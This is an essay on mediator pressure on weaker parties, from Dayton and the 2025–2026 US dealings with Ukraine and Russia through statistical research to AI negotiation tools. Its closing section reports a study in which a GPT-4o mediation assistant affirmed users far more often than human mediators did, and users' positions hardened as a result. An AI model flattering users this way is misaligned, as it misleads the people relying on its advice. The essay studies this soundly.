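When Christopher and Holbrooke brought Izetbegović the offer on Brčko, he said, "It is not a just peace." After a pause he added, "But my people need peace." He told Bosnians in public that the peace might not be just but was "more just than the continuation of war".

He had also asked each member of his delegation what they thought of the agreement. Komšić and Zubak, the two Croats who had fought to keep Posavina, opposed signing, and the others supported it. Komšić later wrote that the agreement had secured peace but was unjust and full of contradictions.

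## American pressure on Ukraine, 2025 and 2026

The United States armed Ukraine and gave it intelligence after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. American mediators could therefore threaten to withdraw this help, as they could with the Bosnian government at Dayton. President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to end the war at once. His special envoys, the property developer Steve Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, negotiated with the Ukrainian and Russian governments.

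Officials in Washington and Kyiv told reporters about many of the threats within days, so the record is unusually full. It is also uneven, because Ukrainian officials had a reason to publicise American pressure, while the Kremlin had no reason to admit that pressure had worked.

| Date | Side affected | American measure | What that side did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Ukraine | Suspension of military aid and intelligence | Accepted a 30-day ceasefire |
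| August 2025 | Russia | An extra 25 percent tariff on India for buying Russian oil, later withdrawn | Putin met Trump in Alaska but agreed to no ceasefire |
| October 2025 | Russia | Sanctions on the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil | No ceasefire |
| November 2025 | Ukraine | The 28-point plan, with a deadline of 27 November | Negotiated a different text |
| September 2026 | Russia | A law threatening tariffs on buyers of Russian oil and gas | No ceasefire; Trump waived the tariffs in October |
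| October 2026 | Ukraine | Threats to end intelligence and arms sales over strikes on Russian refineries | Stopped the strikes for about three days |
| October 2026 | Russia | Relief from sanctions on diesel | Promised diesel, and kept bombing Ukraine's power system |
| October and November 2026 | Ukraine | Requests to leave the Donbas, later linked to NATO membership | Refused to cede land, but offered to consult the public on a full package |

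### The suspension of March 2025

Trump suspended military aid on 3 March 2025, three days after a public quarrel with President Volodymyr Zelensky in the Oval Office, and suspended intelligence sharing within the next two days. On 11 March, at talks in Jeddah, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored both. Zelensky had previously wanted security guarantees before the fighting stopped.

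The United States asked Russia for the same ceasefire. Vladimir Putin attached conditions and agreed only to pause attacks on energy facilities, but the United States did not punish him as it had punished Ukraine. Still, Ukraine's concession hurt it less than it might seem, because it left Russia as the side refusing a truce.

### How the 28-point plan changed

Witkoff and Kushner worked on the 28-point plan in October 2025 with Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund. Reuters reported in November, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the plan drew on a paper Russians had written and given to the administration. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States had written the plan, with contributions from both sides.

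The published text required Ukraine to leave the part of the Donetsk region it still held, limit its army to 600,000 troops and commit in its constitution not to join NATO. Russia would rejoin the G8 and receive sanctions relief in stages. Trump wanted an answer by 27 November, and Reuters reported that American officials had threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons if Kyiv refused.

Britain, France and Germany drafted changes to the plan that raised the limit on Ukraine's army to 800,000 in peacetime and made the existing front line the starting point for talks on territory. American and Ukrainian officials revised the plan in Geneva on 23 November, and Trump then dropped the deadline. A 20-point version that Zelensky presented in December kept the higher limit and left the Donbas unresolved.

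A Russian source text gave Moscow the advantage that Israel had at Camp David in 2000, when the Americans showed Israel their ideas first. It would not by itself make the plan unfair, since a mediator has to start from somebody's demands. Ukraine and its allies put their effort into removing Russian terms from an American document, and partly succeeded. The threat therefore got Kyiv to negotiate over the plan but not to accept the hardest demand.

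### The refinery strikes

Talks stopped in February 2026. Ukraine blamed the United States' focus on its war with Iran, while Jared Kushner says there was another reason that is not public, according to LB.ua's *Віткофф і Кушнер провели закриту зустріч із сенаторами США щодо України* (2026). By autumn, Ukraine and the United States were quarrelling over Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian oil refineries, which American officials believed were raising US fuel prices.

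According to an American official cited in UNN's *The United States threatened to leave Ukraine without intelligence* (2026), a summary of an Axios report, Trump asked Zelensky about six times to stop the strikes and, after Kyiv ignored him, decided to allow purchases of Russian diesel. A Ukrainian official said that Witkoff and Kushner warned the Ukrainians at talks in Miami that they could lose American intelligence.

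Trump announced the diesel deal on 9 October, after a call with Putin. The next day he suggested Ukrainians replace Zelensky if they wanted the war to end, and on 11 October he declared an "energy ceasefire". The Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to cut intel sharing, arms shipments to Ukraine* reports that the announcement surprised Moscow and Kyiv. Ukrainian officials said Americans then phoned Ukraine's top commanders and threatened to stop sharing intelligence and to stop PURL, the scheme through which NATO members pay for American weapons for Ukraine. PURL had supplied $6.7 billion worth of weapons in its first year.

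This threat went further than withholding a gift, because other governments were paying for the weapons and Ukraine had no quick substitute for them.

Zelensky told journalists later that month that Ukraine had paused its attacks on Russian refineries for 72 hours (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine paused attacks on oil refineries for 3 days*). Russia hit a power plant in Kharkiv within hours of Trump's announcement and continued its attacks. Ukraine struck the Ryazan refinery on 15 October.

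A truce limited to refineries, though binding on both governments, would have protected only Russia's, because Russia wrecked Ukraine's only refinery long ago. Zelensky offered to stop attacking refineries if Russia stopped attacking all energy facilities. According to the American official, Trump did not consider Ukrainian attacks on refineries equivalent to Russian attacks on the power system.

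#### Whether Washington carried out the threat

Zelensky said that Ukraine had stopped receiving American warnings of incoming ballistic missiles and that its satellite links had slowed. On 18 October he said the warnings had returned. Rubio blamed a software fault, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Trump's Ukraine negotiators face bipartisan pushback during closed-door Senate briefing* (2026). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called Zelensky's accusation "very reckless".

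A similar dispute followed in November over Starshield, the military satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Kyiv said its drones lost their connection above 161 kilometres an hour. SpaceX blamed a technical problem and denied imposing limits, according to Ta Nea's *Δώσε το Ντονμπάς για να μπεις στο ΝΑΤΟ* (2026). The evidence that American officials made threats in October is good, because Axios drew on sources in both governments. It is unproven that the officials acted on those threats, but if a warning system fails days after such a threat, the failure will look like punishment to the threatened side.

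### Relief for Russia

Congress had tried to give Trump more leverage over Moscow. The Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which he signed in mid-September 2026, threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent on the biggest buyers of Russian oil and gas. On 16 October, days before it took effect, he waived most of the act, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump waives many Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they were to take effect* (2026).

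The diesel licence of 9 October was also broad. In an opinion column, *Inside the legal design of America's Russia sanctions U-turn*, the illicit finance consultant Miyares points out that earlier licences lasted 30 days and covered only cargoes already at sea, while this one covers Russian diesel sold anywhere in the world until April 2027. The volumes Russia promised amount to less than two weeks of American demand, and a 2022 law still bans US imports of Russian energy. Miyares concludes that Moscow gained markets and revenue without agreeing to a ceasefire or making any other concession to Ukraine.

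Washington kept some leverage after granting this relief, since it could let the licence expire or withdraw the waiver. But the public terms did not tie either one to Russia's actions in Ukraine.

### Land for NATO membership

The demand that Ukraine leave the Donbas, the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk, outlasted the 28-point plan. On 19 October 2026, NV's *U.S. demands Ukraine withdraw forces from Donbas, offers no concessions* (2026) cited a single unnamed source in the Ukrainian government for the claim that Washington wanted a complete withdrawal and offered nothing in return.

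Less than four weeks later, after talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, Zelensky said the American envoys had asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas if it joined NATO. "It was the first time this had been raised," he said, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington’s negotiation tactics* (2026). He said a package would also need other things, including money for the army and for reconstruction. If Washington and other NATO members confirmed all of it, he would ask Ukrainians whether they accepted. *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off* (Percival, 2026) reports that he ruled out recognising occupied land as Russian or writing neutrality into the constitution.

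The terms under discussion had improved for Ukraine since the 2025 plan, which asked for the same land but ruled out NATO membership. Refusal had brought better terms, as it did for Arafat in 2000, although the envoys had only asked a question and had not made a proposal. The United States cannot grant membership alone, because every NATO member has to agree, and Putin has long treated it as a red line. The land includes a belt of fortified cities that Russian forces have failed to take in fighting dating back to 2014. Ukraine would lose it immediately in return for protection that depended on some thirty governments keeping a promise.

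### The administration's case and its critics

American officials argue that the war will end only on terms Putin accepts. The official who spoke to Axios conceded that Putin was launching heavy strikes but thought he was open to ending the war, and said Washington wanted a proposal "acceptable enough to him for him to agree to stop". Kushner told reporters that what leaders on both sides say in public is "very different" from what they say in private, according to Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner brief the Senate on Russia–Ukraine peace talks* (2026). He also said American negotiators had asked for ceasefires.

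Bessent denies that Washington has sided with Moscow. In Anews' *Bessent says no Russian sanctions lifted despite Trump waiver* (2026), he calls the sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil a "catastrophic blow" to the Russian energy industry and cites continued intelligence, satellite access and arms sales to Ukraine. He says the waiver held back new measures, and that the only existing one it lifted was the embargo on diesel. He adds that Europeans have paid Russia more for energy than they have given Ukraine.

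The 2025 sanctions are the best evidence for Bessent's argument, because they hurt the stronger side and a government that simply favoured Russia would hardly have imposed them. Later decisions weaken his argument. Besides the diesel licence, the Treasury extended a waiver of sanctions on Lukoil itself until 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027*).

Critics think the United States is pressing the wrong side. Jeanne Shaheen, the leading Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, says there will be no progress until Washington puts more pressure on Putin. Her colleague Chris Van Hollen accuses the administration of withholding interceptor missiles that Ukraine urgently needs, and he thinks this effectively sides with Russia. President Emmanuel Macron of France has warned that anyone who limits Ukraine's means of defence pushes it towards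 an unjust peace and leaves Europe "permanently vulnerable".

The two camps disagree mainly about whether Putin would accept a settlement. If he would, a mediator has to find out on what terms, and pressing Ukraine might make that settlement possible. But if he prefers to keep fighting, he will treat each Ukrainian concession as the starting point for his next demand. He added demands after the November round, including that NATO pull back beyond the former Warsaw Pact countries, according to Focus.ua's *Продуктивная встреча* (2026). The same report, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Rubio acknowledged to NATO foreign ministers on 2 December that Putin does not really want peace. If that is Rubio's view, he agrees with the critics of American pressure about Putin's intentions.

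### The talks in early December 2026

Witkoff and Kushner briefed the Senate committee on 1 December, for the first time in almost two years as envoys. Kushner claimed "a lot of progress" on postwar security arrangements, but there was no date for another round of talks with Russia and Ukraine, according to Arab News' *Trump envoy says progress made in Ukraine talks, Democrats skeptical*. Kushner hoped to show Moscow the proposals very soon. Zelensky said on 30 November that he had discussed specific options for guarantees with the American commander in Europe, and that both the American and European sides had confirmed them.

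On 3 December the envoys met the national security advisers of Britain, France and Germany in Washington, and Witkoff called the meeting productive. Kushner had said in November that he wanted direct talks between Moscow and European governments. Russian officials were meanwhile refusing to negotiate with Britain or France, and cited a transcript of a conversation between the two countries' leaders, which UNN's *While the Kremlin rejects talks with London and Paris* (2026) describes as fake. Putin had told the envoys that he would not accept foreign troops in Ukraine, which some of the guarantees might require.

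Zelensky says the envoys want an agreement preferably by January. Trump denies having set a deadline.

### Whether the United States was a mediator

Zartman and Touval's definition of a mediator excludes a state that tries to help one side win. The United States had done that for Ukraine for three years before Trump took office, and American intelligence still helped Ukraine fight after he did. On this reading, the United States was Ukraine's patron rather than a mediator, and its threats to Ukraine resemble Mozambique's threats to the Patriotic Front in 1979.

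Past support for one side does not disqualify a mediator, though. The Soviet Union had long backed India when it mediated between India and Pakistan at Tashkent. Russia and Ukraine both kept receiving Witkoff and Kushner, and Ukrainian officials saw little reason to seek their removal even after Kushner had praised Putin as a "grandmaster of politics". Ukraine was also free to refuse the territorial terms, and it did. Washington was therefore a mediator, even though it had supported Ukraine in the past and its proposals often favoured Russia.

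Trump announced the energy ceasefire without the agreement of either government, then enforced it only against Ukraine. He was also protecting his own political interests, since fuel prices were high and the midterm elections were weeks away.

As Touval would expect, the United States obtained concessions from its client, Ukraine, in March 2025 and October 2026, but Russia gave Ukraine nothing lasting in return either time.

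### Weakness or dependence

The dispute over refineries helps distinguish the two explanations. Washington pressured Ukraine over its use of a weapon that was hurting Russia, so weakness on the battlefield cannot have been the reason. It could make the demand because Ukraine needed American warnings of missile attacks and American interceptors. Russia needed much less from the United States, and punishing it through the oil market risked raising prices for American voters. Threatening Ukraine therefore had fewer drawbacks for Washington, which is consistent with the critics' third premise.

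Ukraine's weakness mattered more in the demands on territory. Russia could expect to go on fighting without American help, so the American envoys looked for terms that would persuade it to stop, including the transfer of Ukrainian land. Yet Ukraine's position was poor partly because Washington might withdraw its support. Ukraine had held the fortified cities of the Donbas with American intelligence and European money, and losing that intelligence would have given it less warning of Russian attacks.

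Ukraine depended on the United States but did not always give in to its pressure. It resumed its strikes after three days and had still not agreed to leave the Donbas a year after the first deadline. Pressing Ukraine may also soon become politically harder. Both Republicans and Democrats objected to the diesel deal, and Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Zelensky has said he may appeal to Congress if Trump does not persuade Putin to end the war.

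## What studies of many conflicts show

Camp David, Oslo and Dayton are famous partly because they were unusual, while statistical studies cover hundreds of lesser-known disputes. According to Kydd, most of these studies assume that mediation works and examine which features of the mediator or the dispute make it more successful, which is a different question from whom the mediator pressed. He also cites two studies whose results suggest that mediation works. Dixon studied 640 disputes between states after the Second World War and linked mediation to less escalation and more peaceful settlements. Walter found that governments and rebels were 39 percent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than on their own.

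### Mediators with ties to one side

In 1999 Christopher Gelpi tested whether an alliance lets a mediator restrain its partner, much as Touval would expect. He studied mediation efforts by state leaders in crises between states from 1918 to 1988, using data from the International Crisis Behavior project. According to Kydd's summary, challengers, the states trying to change the status quo, did worse when they were allied with the mediator. The effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

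Gelpi's result suggests that mediators get concessions from states that have ties to them and perhaps depend on them. It does not show that the weaker side concedes, because a challenger allied with a great power may be stronger or weaker than its opponent. Such a challenger may also do worse without being pressured, because a state that counts on a powerful ally may start crises it has little chance of winning.

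Most recent wars are between a government and rebels. *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers* (Svensson 2007) examined all armed conflicts within states from 1989 to 2003, treating each pair of opponents separately. Mediators on the government's side made a negotiated settlement more likely, while mediators on the rebels' side had no significant effect.

Svensson's explanation is that the government loses some authority in a settlement, while the rebels gain legitimacy, time and access to official structures, all of which they could later use against it. The government therefore doubts the rebels' promises, and a mediator it regards as a friend can calm its fears.

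Governments are usually the stronger side, so in these data mediators friendly to the stronger side get more agreements. Touval could say that such mediators get the government to agree, and the critics could say that they pressure the rebels. Svensson's own explanation doesn't require pressure on either side. All three explanations predict more settlements, so counting settlements, as the study does, can't show which is right.

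#### What the agreements contain

The content of a settlement says more about who gained. Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, compared 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Those reached with biased mediators were more likely to include power-sharing, security guarantees from outside powers and provisions on justice. In Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, he separates the results by the side the mediator favoured:

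| Mediator's ties | Terms that were more common |
|---|---|
| To the rebels | Political power-sharing; security guarantees from third parties |
| To the government | Amnesties for the government side; territorial power-sharing |

Three of these four kinds of terms mostly help the side the mediator favours. Rebels who give up their weapons need outside guarantees, and officials who fear prosecution want an amnesty. Territorial power-sharing is different, since self-rule for a region is usually a concession by the government. On balance, the pattern is more consistent with mediators protecting the side they favour than with mediators extracting concessions from it. But a list of clauses does not show how much either side conceded. Rebels who were close to victory and settled for a few ministries have given up a great deal, even though the agreement counts as power-sharing.

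Svensson also argues that neutral mediators take part mainly to end the war, and so have an incentive to hurry the parties into an agreement at the expense of its quality. If he is right, a mediator with no favourite can still harm the side that most needs guarantees, which will often be the weaker one. The evidence is indirect, because he compared the contents of agreements, not how hard the mediators hurried each party. Another possible explanation is that a state with the troops to guarantee a settlement is more likely to have taken sides in the war.

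Svensson judges bias by past support, so a mediator who once armed a government counts as biased towards it even while threatening it at the talks. If several mediators work together and one is biased, he counts the whole effort as biased. The biased group therefore includes some neutral mediators, whose work may account for part of its success.

He adds that neutral conduct is hard to define when one side is much weaker. Treating both sides alike can undermine the weaker one, but strengthening it makes the mediator look partisan. Norway faced this problem in Sri Lanka. It supported the organisation that the rebel Tamil Tigers had set up for the peace process, and the Sinhalese majority saw Norway as favouring the rebels.

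#### A friend on each side

Almost half of civil war mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator. In *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, Menninga adds up all the mediators' biases in each effort to measure how evenly they are spread between the government and the rebels. Balanced efforts were more likely to produce an agreement, but only when there were few mediators. Balance also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence, though not as she had expected.

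A weaker party might benefit from this arrangement because it has a friend among the mediators. But that friend could also be the one who gets it to concede, as Mozambique did with the Patriotic Front in 1979. Menninga measures whether the parties sign an agreement and whether the violence stops, which doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Which disputes get a mediator

Menninga cites Gartner and Bercovitch, who separate what mediators achieve from the kind of dispute they take on, which is usually one that the parties could not settle alone. Because of this selection, comparing success rates with and without mediators can mislead. Suppose 100 easy disputes have no mediator, and 80 end in agreement. Mediators take on another 100 disputes, all hard, and settle 40, where only 20 would have ended in agreement without help. Mediation has doubled the success rate in the hard disputes,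 yet a simple comparison shows 40 percent with a mediator and 80 percent without one.

Threats raise the same difficulty. They will look less effective than they are if mediators threaten only after persuasion has failed, and more effective than they are if powerful states choose crises in which they expect their threats to work.

Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, looks at who offers to mediate. He argues that the outsiders most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. The argument depends on his claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, which he supports with qualitative evidence. That claim conflicts with Svensson's findings on mediators close to governments, and Beber's evidence cannot by itself overturn a statistical result. His warning about selection still applies to Svensson's findings. If neutral and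 biased mediators work in different wars, part of the difference between their agreements comes from the wars.

The parties also choose whether to accept mediation. In a report on his research, Svensson writes that opponents in civil wars, unlike those in wars between states, accept it only in the most costly conflicts. Clayton, in *Relative rebel strength and the onset and outcome of civil war mediation*, argues that rebels who are stronger relative to the government have a better chance of a settlement because they can threaten its survival, and the fear of future violence makes it more willing to deal with them.

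Datasets of mediation probably contain few of the weakest rebel groups, because a government that can ignore a movement doesn't need its signature, and a mediator has no reason to press the movement for one. The weaker parties that do appear in the data are vulnerable, but still strong enough that someone wants their agreement. A study of these parties could find little pressure on the weaker side while missing groups that were left out of the talks, as the Palestinians were at Camp David in 1978.

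### Threats, rewards and unequal power

*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compares three mediator roles, facilitation, formulation and manipulation, in international crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation, the use of the mediator's own rewards and punishments, had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement and whether the crisis abated. Facilitation did the most to produce a lasting reduction in tension. Beardsley and colleagues recommend a balance of the three roles.

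This supports the claim that leverage gets agreements signed, but the category of manipulation covers very different conduct. A mediator might threaten to cut off the weaker side's aid or, as Zartman and Touval recommend, send it arms to keep it from losing. Both count as manipulation in the data, although the threat makes the weaker side's fallback worse and the arms make it better.

In an earlier study, some of the same researchers came somewhat closer to asking who gained. Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003), in *Mediating International Crises*, combined the historical data with experiments on human subjects. Crises with a mediator more often ended in compromise. In the experiments, mediation shortened the crisis and left the parties more satisfied with the outcome, and a manipulative style was more likely than a facilitative one to produce a favourable result.

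Compromise is weak evidence against the idea that mediators simply make the weaker side surrender. Both sides have to give something, but a compromise can still leave one side with 90 percent of what was in dispute and the other with 10. Average satisfaction can also hide differences between the sides. If the stronger side rates an agreement 9 out of 10 and the weaker side rates it 3, the average is 6, the same as when both rate it 6.

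*Power Play* (Quinn, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2006) examines how the mediator's style and the balance of power between the opponents together affect whether a crisis ends in agreement and whether tension falls in the long run. Of all these designs, it comes nearest to testing the critics' charge, because it takes into account that one party may be much weaker. But if manipulation produces more agreements when power is unequal, critics would say that the weaker side gave in, while Zartman and Touval would say that the mediator had supported the weaker side until both wanted a deal. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know what each side conceded.

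#### Two kinds of leverage

In *Finding a Peace that Lasts*, Reid (2017) objects that researchers have equated leverage with material power. She divides leverage into capability, which comes from economic resources and power, and credibility, which comes from historical and cultural ties that help a mediator understand the conflict. According to Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements*, she studied mediation attempts in civil wars from 1989 to 2006 and found that capability made the parties more likely to sign. Agreements reached with credibility leverage lasted more than twice as long as those reached without it. EBA (2017), a Swedish committee that evaluates foreign aid, reports that coercive mediation brings faster deals but sometimes a less durable peace.

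Capability describes a mediator's resources, not how it uses them. The United States would count as a capable mediator whether or not it had threatened anyone. Reid's finding is therefore consistent with mediators threatening the weaker side, threatening the stronger side or giving generous aid to both.

*Complementary mediation* (2020) makes a related argument for combining mediators. It argues that mediators draw influence from ties to the parties and a believable commitment to stay involved, as well as from material strength, and that an agreement is most likely when these sources work together. A dependent party could find such a group hard to resist, since a friendly mediator and one that funds it would both be urging it to sign. It could also find the group reassuring, so again the signature alone does not show whether the party felt pressured or reassured.

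### What the data leave out

Nearly all of these studies have the same limitation. Researchers record how a mediator behaved, or what resources and friends it had, and whether the parties signed, but seldom which party was threatened or how the parties divided the gains.

Landwehr notes that many studies of leverage measure only whether the parties signed an agreement. Some researchers distinguish between a ceasefire, a partial settlement and a full one. Others ask whether the parties were satisfied, or whether the mediator achieved its own goals. Under this last measure, an unfair result could count as a success if the mediator wanted the weaker side to give way.

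In the critics' invented example, a threat to either side raises the chance of agreement by the same amount. A dataset that records only mediation styles and signatures would therefore look the same whether mediators always threatened the weaker side or always threatened the stronger one, even though the terms of the agreements would differ.

Adding the terms of signed agreements would help, but it would leave out the threats that failed. Suppose mediators threaten each side 100 times, and the weaker side gives in 60 times and the stronger side 30 times. A researcher who looked only at concessions that followed threats would find that two thirds came from the weaker side, and might wrongly conclude that mediators prefer to press it, when it was actually just more likely to give in.

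The gap has practical causes. Signings are public and dated, but mediators make many of their threats in private. To say how much a party conceded, a researcher also has to judge what it would have got without a deal.

### Coding that would test the charge

A dataset built for this question would have one entry for each party in each round of talks, including rounds without threats and talks that failed. For every entry, researchers would record:

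- each threat, promise or assurance the mediator gave that party, how serious it was, and whether the mediator carried it out;
- the party's fallback before the round;
- how much the party relied on the mediator for arms, aid or recognition, and how soon it could replace them;
- the mediator's past ties to the party, and what it would have cost the mediator to press it;
- who had drafted the text under discussion, and which party was refusing it;
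- the party's position on each issue before and after the round, and what it finally got compared with its fallback.

The people who judge each party's fallback should use only documents from before the round of talks and should not know how the round ended. Otherwise they may call a party weak because it conceded, which would make the finding that weak parties concede true by definition.

Researchers could then take every round in which the mediator threatened only one of the two parties, A or B, and ask what predicts the target:

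log(*P*(A) / *P*(B)) = β₁*W* + β₂*D* + β₃*F* + β₄*H*

*P*(A) is the probability that the mediator threatens A, and *P*(B) is the probability that it threatens B. *W* is 1 if A is the weaker party, −1 if B is, and 0 if they are equal. *D*, *F* and *H* are coded the same way for the party more dependent on the mediator, the party closer to the mediator, and the party resisting the mediator's proposal. If β₁ were 0.7 and the other terms were zero, the mediator would be about twice as likely to threaten the weaker party as the stronger one.

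| Claim about mediators | What the estimates should show |
|---|---|
| They press the weaker party because it is weak | β₁ above zero |
| They press the party that depends on them | β₂ above zero |
| They press their friend, as Touval expects | β₃ above zero |
| They protect their friend and press its opponent, as Che argues | β₃ below zero |
| They press whoever is refusing | β₄ above zero, and the others close to zero |

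If mediators aimed two thirds of their threats at the weaker side, about a hundred independent rounds would probably be enough to distinguish this from an even split. Telling the explanations apart would take more rounds, and rounds within the same talks are not independent.

The dataset would also need many cases like the 1975 Sinai talks, in which the side with the better fallback was the one that relied on American arms. If the weaker party were nearly always the dependent one, no statistical method could determine whether its weakness or its dependence led the mediator to threaten it.

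The last term in the equation, *H*, could hide what the critics complain about. If a mediator starts from the stronger side's draft, the weaker side will usually refuse it. The estimates might then attribute the mediator's pressure on the weaker side entirely to its holding out, even though the choice of draft made it hold out. The list therefore includes the origin of the text, and researchers should run the comparison both with and without *H*.

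This coding would still miss threats that left no record. American officials kept extensive records at Camp David and Dayton, while most of the Norwegian papers from Oslo were unavailable to historians for decades, so a dataset built from archives would overrepresent American pressure. A party that depends heavily on its mediator may also concede before anyone threatens it. The dataset would then show a large concession and no threat, as it would for a voluntary compromise.

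## Whether AI assistants that seek agreement would press the weaker side

The mediators at Camp David, Oslo and Dayton all wanted an agreement, but they also had allies, voters or reputations to protect, so it is hard to tell which of these interests led them to press one side. An AI system could aim for agreement without having the other interests. If such a system still presses the weaker side, or advises a mediator to do so, loyalty cannot be the only cause.

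### How diplomats use AI now

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has built a simulator of a Russia-Ukraine peace agreement. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, summarising an article in The Economist, the simulator draws on expert opinion, media analysis and an archive of 374 past peace agreements. Users enter their priorities, and the model drafts an agreement and rates how acceptable its provisions would be to the main parties. In an online version, the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, users can also drag any of 20 items into a draft. Marks below each item show who supports it, opposes it or is willing to negotiate. A panel compares the satisfaction of Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe with a minimum for each.

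According to a column in The Korea Herald, the United Nations used the platform Remesh in late 2020 to collect and analyse the views of thousands of Libyans during the country's peace process. It worked on basic mobile phones and in local dialects, so it may have reached people whom ordinary consultations would have missed. Such a tool could help people who have no seat at the talks, as the Palestinians had none in 1978. A mediator could also learn from it that the public on one side is more tired of the war than its leaders are, which would help the mediator press those leaders.

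The same column describes an assistant that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built for himself with open-source software called NanoClaw and revealed in May 2026. The assistant turns transcripts, speeches and other material, much of it his own, into a searchable database. Balakrishnan thinks technology can take over memory and routine tasks but cannot replace understanding.

Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian envoy who worked with Witkoff and Kushner on the 28-point plan for Ukraine, said at a conference in Moscow in November 2026 that a negotiator can show an AI system a possible agreement and get its suggestions. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* quotes him as saying that the negotiator can then ask, "How can this agreement better reflect Russia's stance". Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* reports that he added that users must check the results every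 time. The Romanian news site Gândul points out that he did not say whether he had used AI in the talks over Ukraine.

### An assistant for one party

Dmitriev was describing an assistant to one party. Its task is to improve the terms for its user, and it owes the other side no more than a lawyer owes an opponent. A mediator's assistant has to find terms that both sides will accept. The critics' charge is about mediators, so it applies to the mediator's assistant. But assistants to the parties can also change which side is weaker in the negotiation.

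AI assistants might help the weaker side most. At Abuja in 2006, the Darfur rebels had to wait for a poor Arabic translation of the draft agreement. It would now take an AI assistant minutes to translate such a draft and list the clauses that affect the rebels. The Sudanese government could have used the same tool, but it needed it less. This is a guess, because nobody at those talks had such tools.

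A weaker party whose AI adviser is too yielding could concede before anyone pressed it. UNIAN quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University as saying that one model, Llama, chose force in 45 percent of cases in simulations, while some others were too yielding. In Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), Benjamin Jensen, who directs the CSIS lab behind the simulator, attributes such differences to the people who write the software.

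An assistant may also harden its user's position by agreeing too readily. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested a system that prepares one person privately for mediation. Thirty-eight students imagined a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 18 talked to a human mediator, each for 8 to 10 minutes. The AI affirmed what the student had said in 36.6 percent of its messages, compared with 18.9 percent for the human mediators. Afterwards, the students' ratings of how important the disputed issues were rose by 0.20 points on a five-point scale in the AI group and fell by 0.36 points in the other group.

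In a second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to challenge vague answers and to ask how realistic the user's hopes were. Affirmation fell to 16.8 percent. They do not report importance ratings for this study, so it is unclear whether the students also became more flexible. Trust in the mediator rose significantly in the first study but not in this one. Nobody in either study went on to negotiate, so the studies did not measure agreement or the division of gains. The groups were also small, and Bergen and Kraus did not test the old and new instructions side by side. Still, the results suggest that a few lines of instructions can change how far an AI goes along with its user, which would matter if only one side had such an assistant.

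The same system writes a report for the human mediator about the user's interests and what to focus on in the joint session. During the conversation, it asks which issues matter most to the user and where the user is flexible. It estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did. Its typical error was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the mediators.

A mediator could use this knowledge to find trades that help both sides, but one who wanted only a signature could use it to find where the weaker side would give way, much as Holst told Peres where Arafat might yield. Bergen and Kraus did not study this risk, but they plan to run the system for all parties to a dispute at once, which would give one mediator information about where each is flexible.

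### Drafting terms that both sides might accept

Suppose a mediator's AI assistant only drafts proposals, which either side can refuse. In the earlier invented example, the stronger side expects 60 points from more fighting and the weaker side expects 15. A mediator who wants only an agreement proposes 72.5 points for the stronger side and 27.5 for the weaker. An AI with the same aim would propose the same division if it correctly estimated what each side expects from more fighting.

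The CSIS simulator has a different aim. According to CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, the final agreement should keep all the main parties' satisfaction above a threshold to prevent future conflict. If each side's threshold in the invented example is what it expects from fighting, every division that gives the weaker side between 15 and 40 points passes. The threshold rules out the worst terms for the weaker side but provides no basis for choosing between 16 points and 39.

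A threshold of this kind also changes with what a party can expect without a deal. If the mediator threatens to cut off arms supplies to the weaker side, and that side's fallback drops to 5 points, a division that gives it only 6 will pass. So a mediator's threat, though made outside the software, could change which divisions the software accepts if the analysts then updated the threshold.

The simulator also sets a minimum for the United States, the mediator in these talks. A draft that satisfied both Russia and Ukraine could therefore still fall short of the US minimum.

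An assistant that redrafts after each refusal could favour whoever refuses most. Suppose it starts with an equal split and gives 5 more points to any side that refuses. The stronger side has good reason to refuse 50 and 55, since it can get 60 by fighting. But it can also keep refusing at 65, 70 and 75. If the weaker side accepts anything above 15, the draft can reach 80 to 20 without the weaker side ever refusing.

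The weaker side could also refuse proposals to keep the terms from moving further against it. Arafat did this in 2000, and his refusals brought better American offers. But holding out is riskier for the side with the worse alternative to a deal. All of this is inference that assumes the assistant follows a simple rule, which a language model may not do.

#### Compromise by distance

Some researchers have built drafting systems that look for a text close to what each side wants. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, tested one in computer simulations. Each simulated person's ideal text is a sentence of at most 15 words about how to deal with global warming. The program turns sentences into lists of numbers to measure how far apart they are in meaning. It picks two groups, has OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write ten sentences that combine their positions,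 and proposes the one closest to the average of the two positions, weighted toward the larger group.

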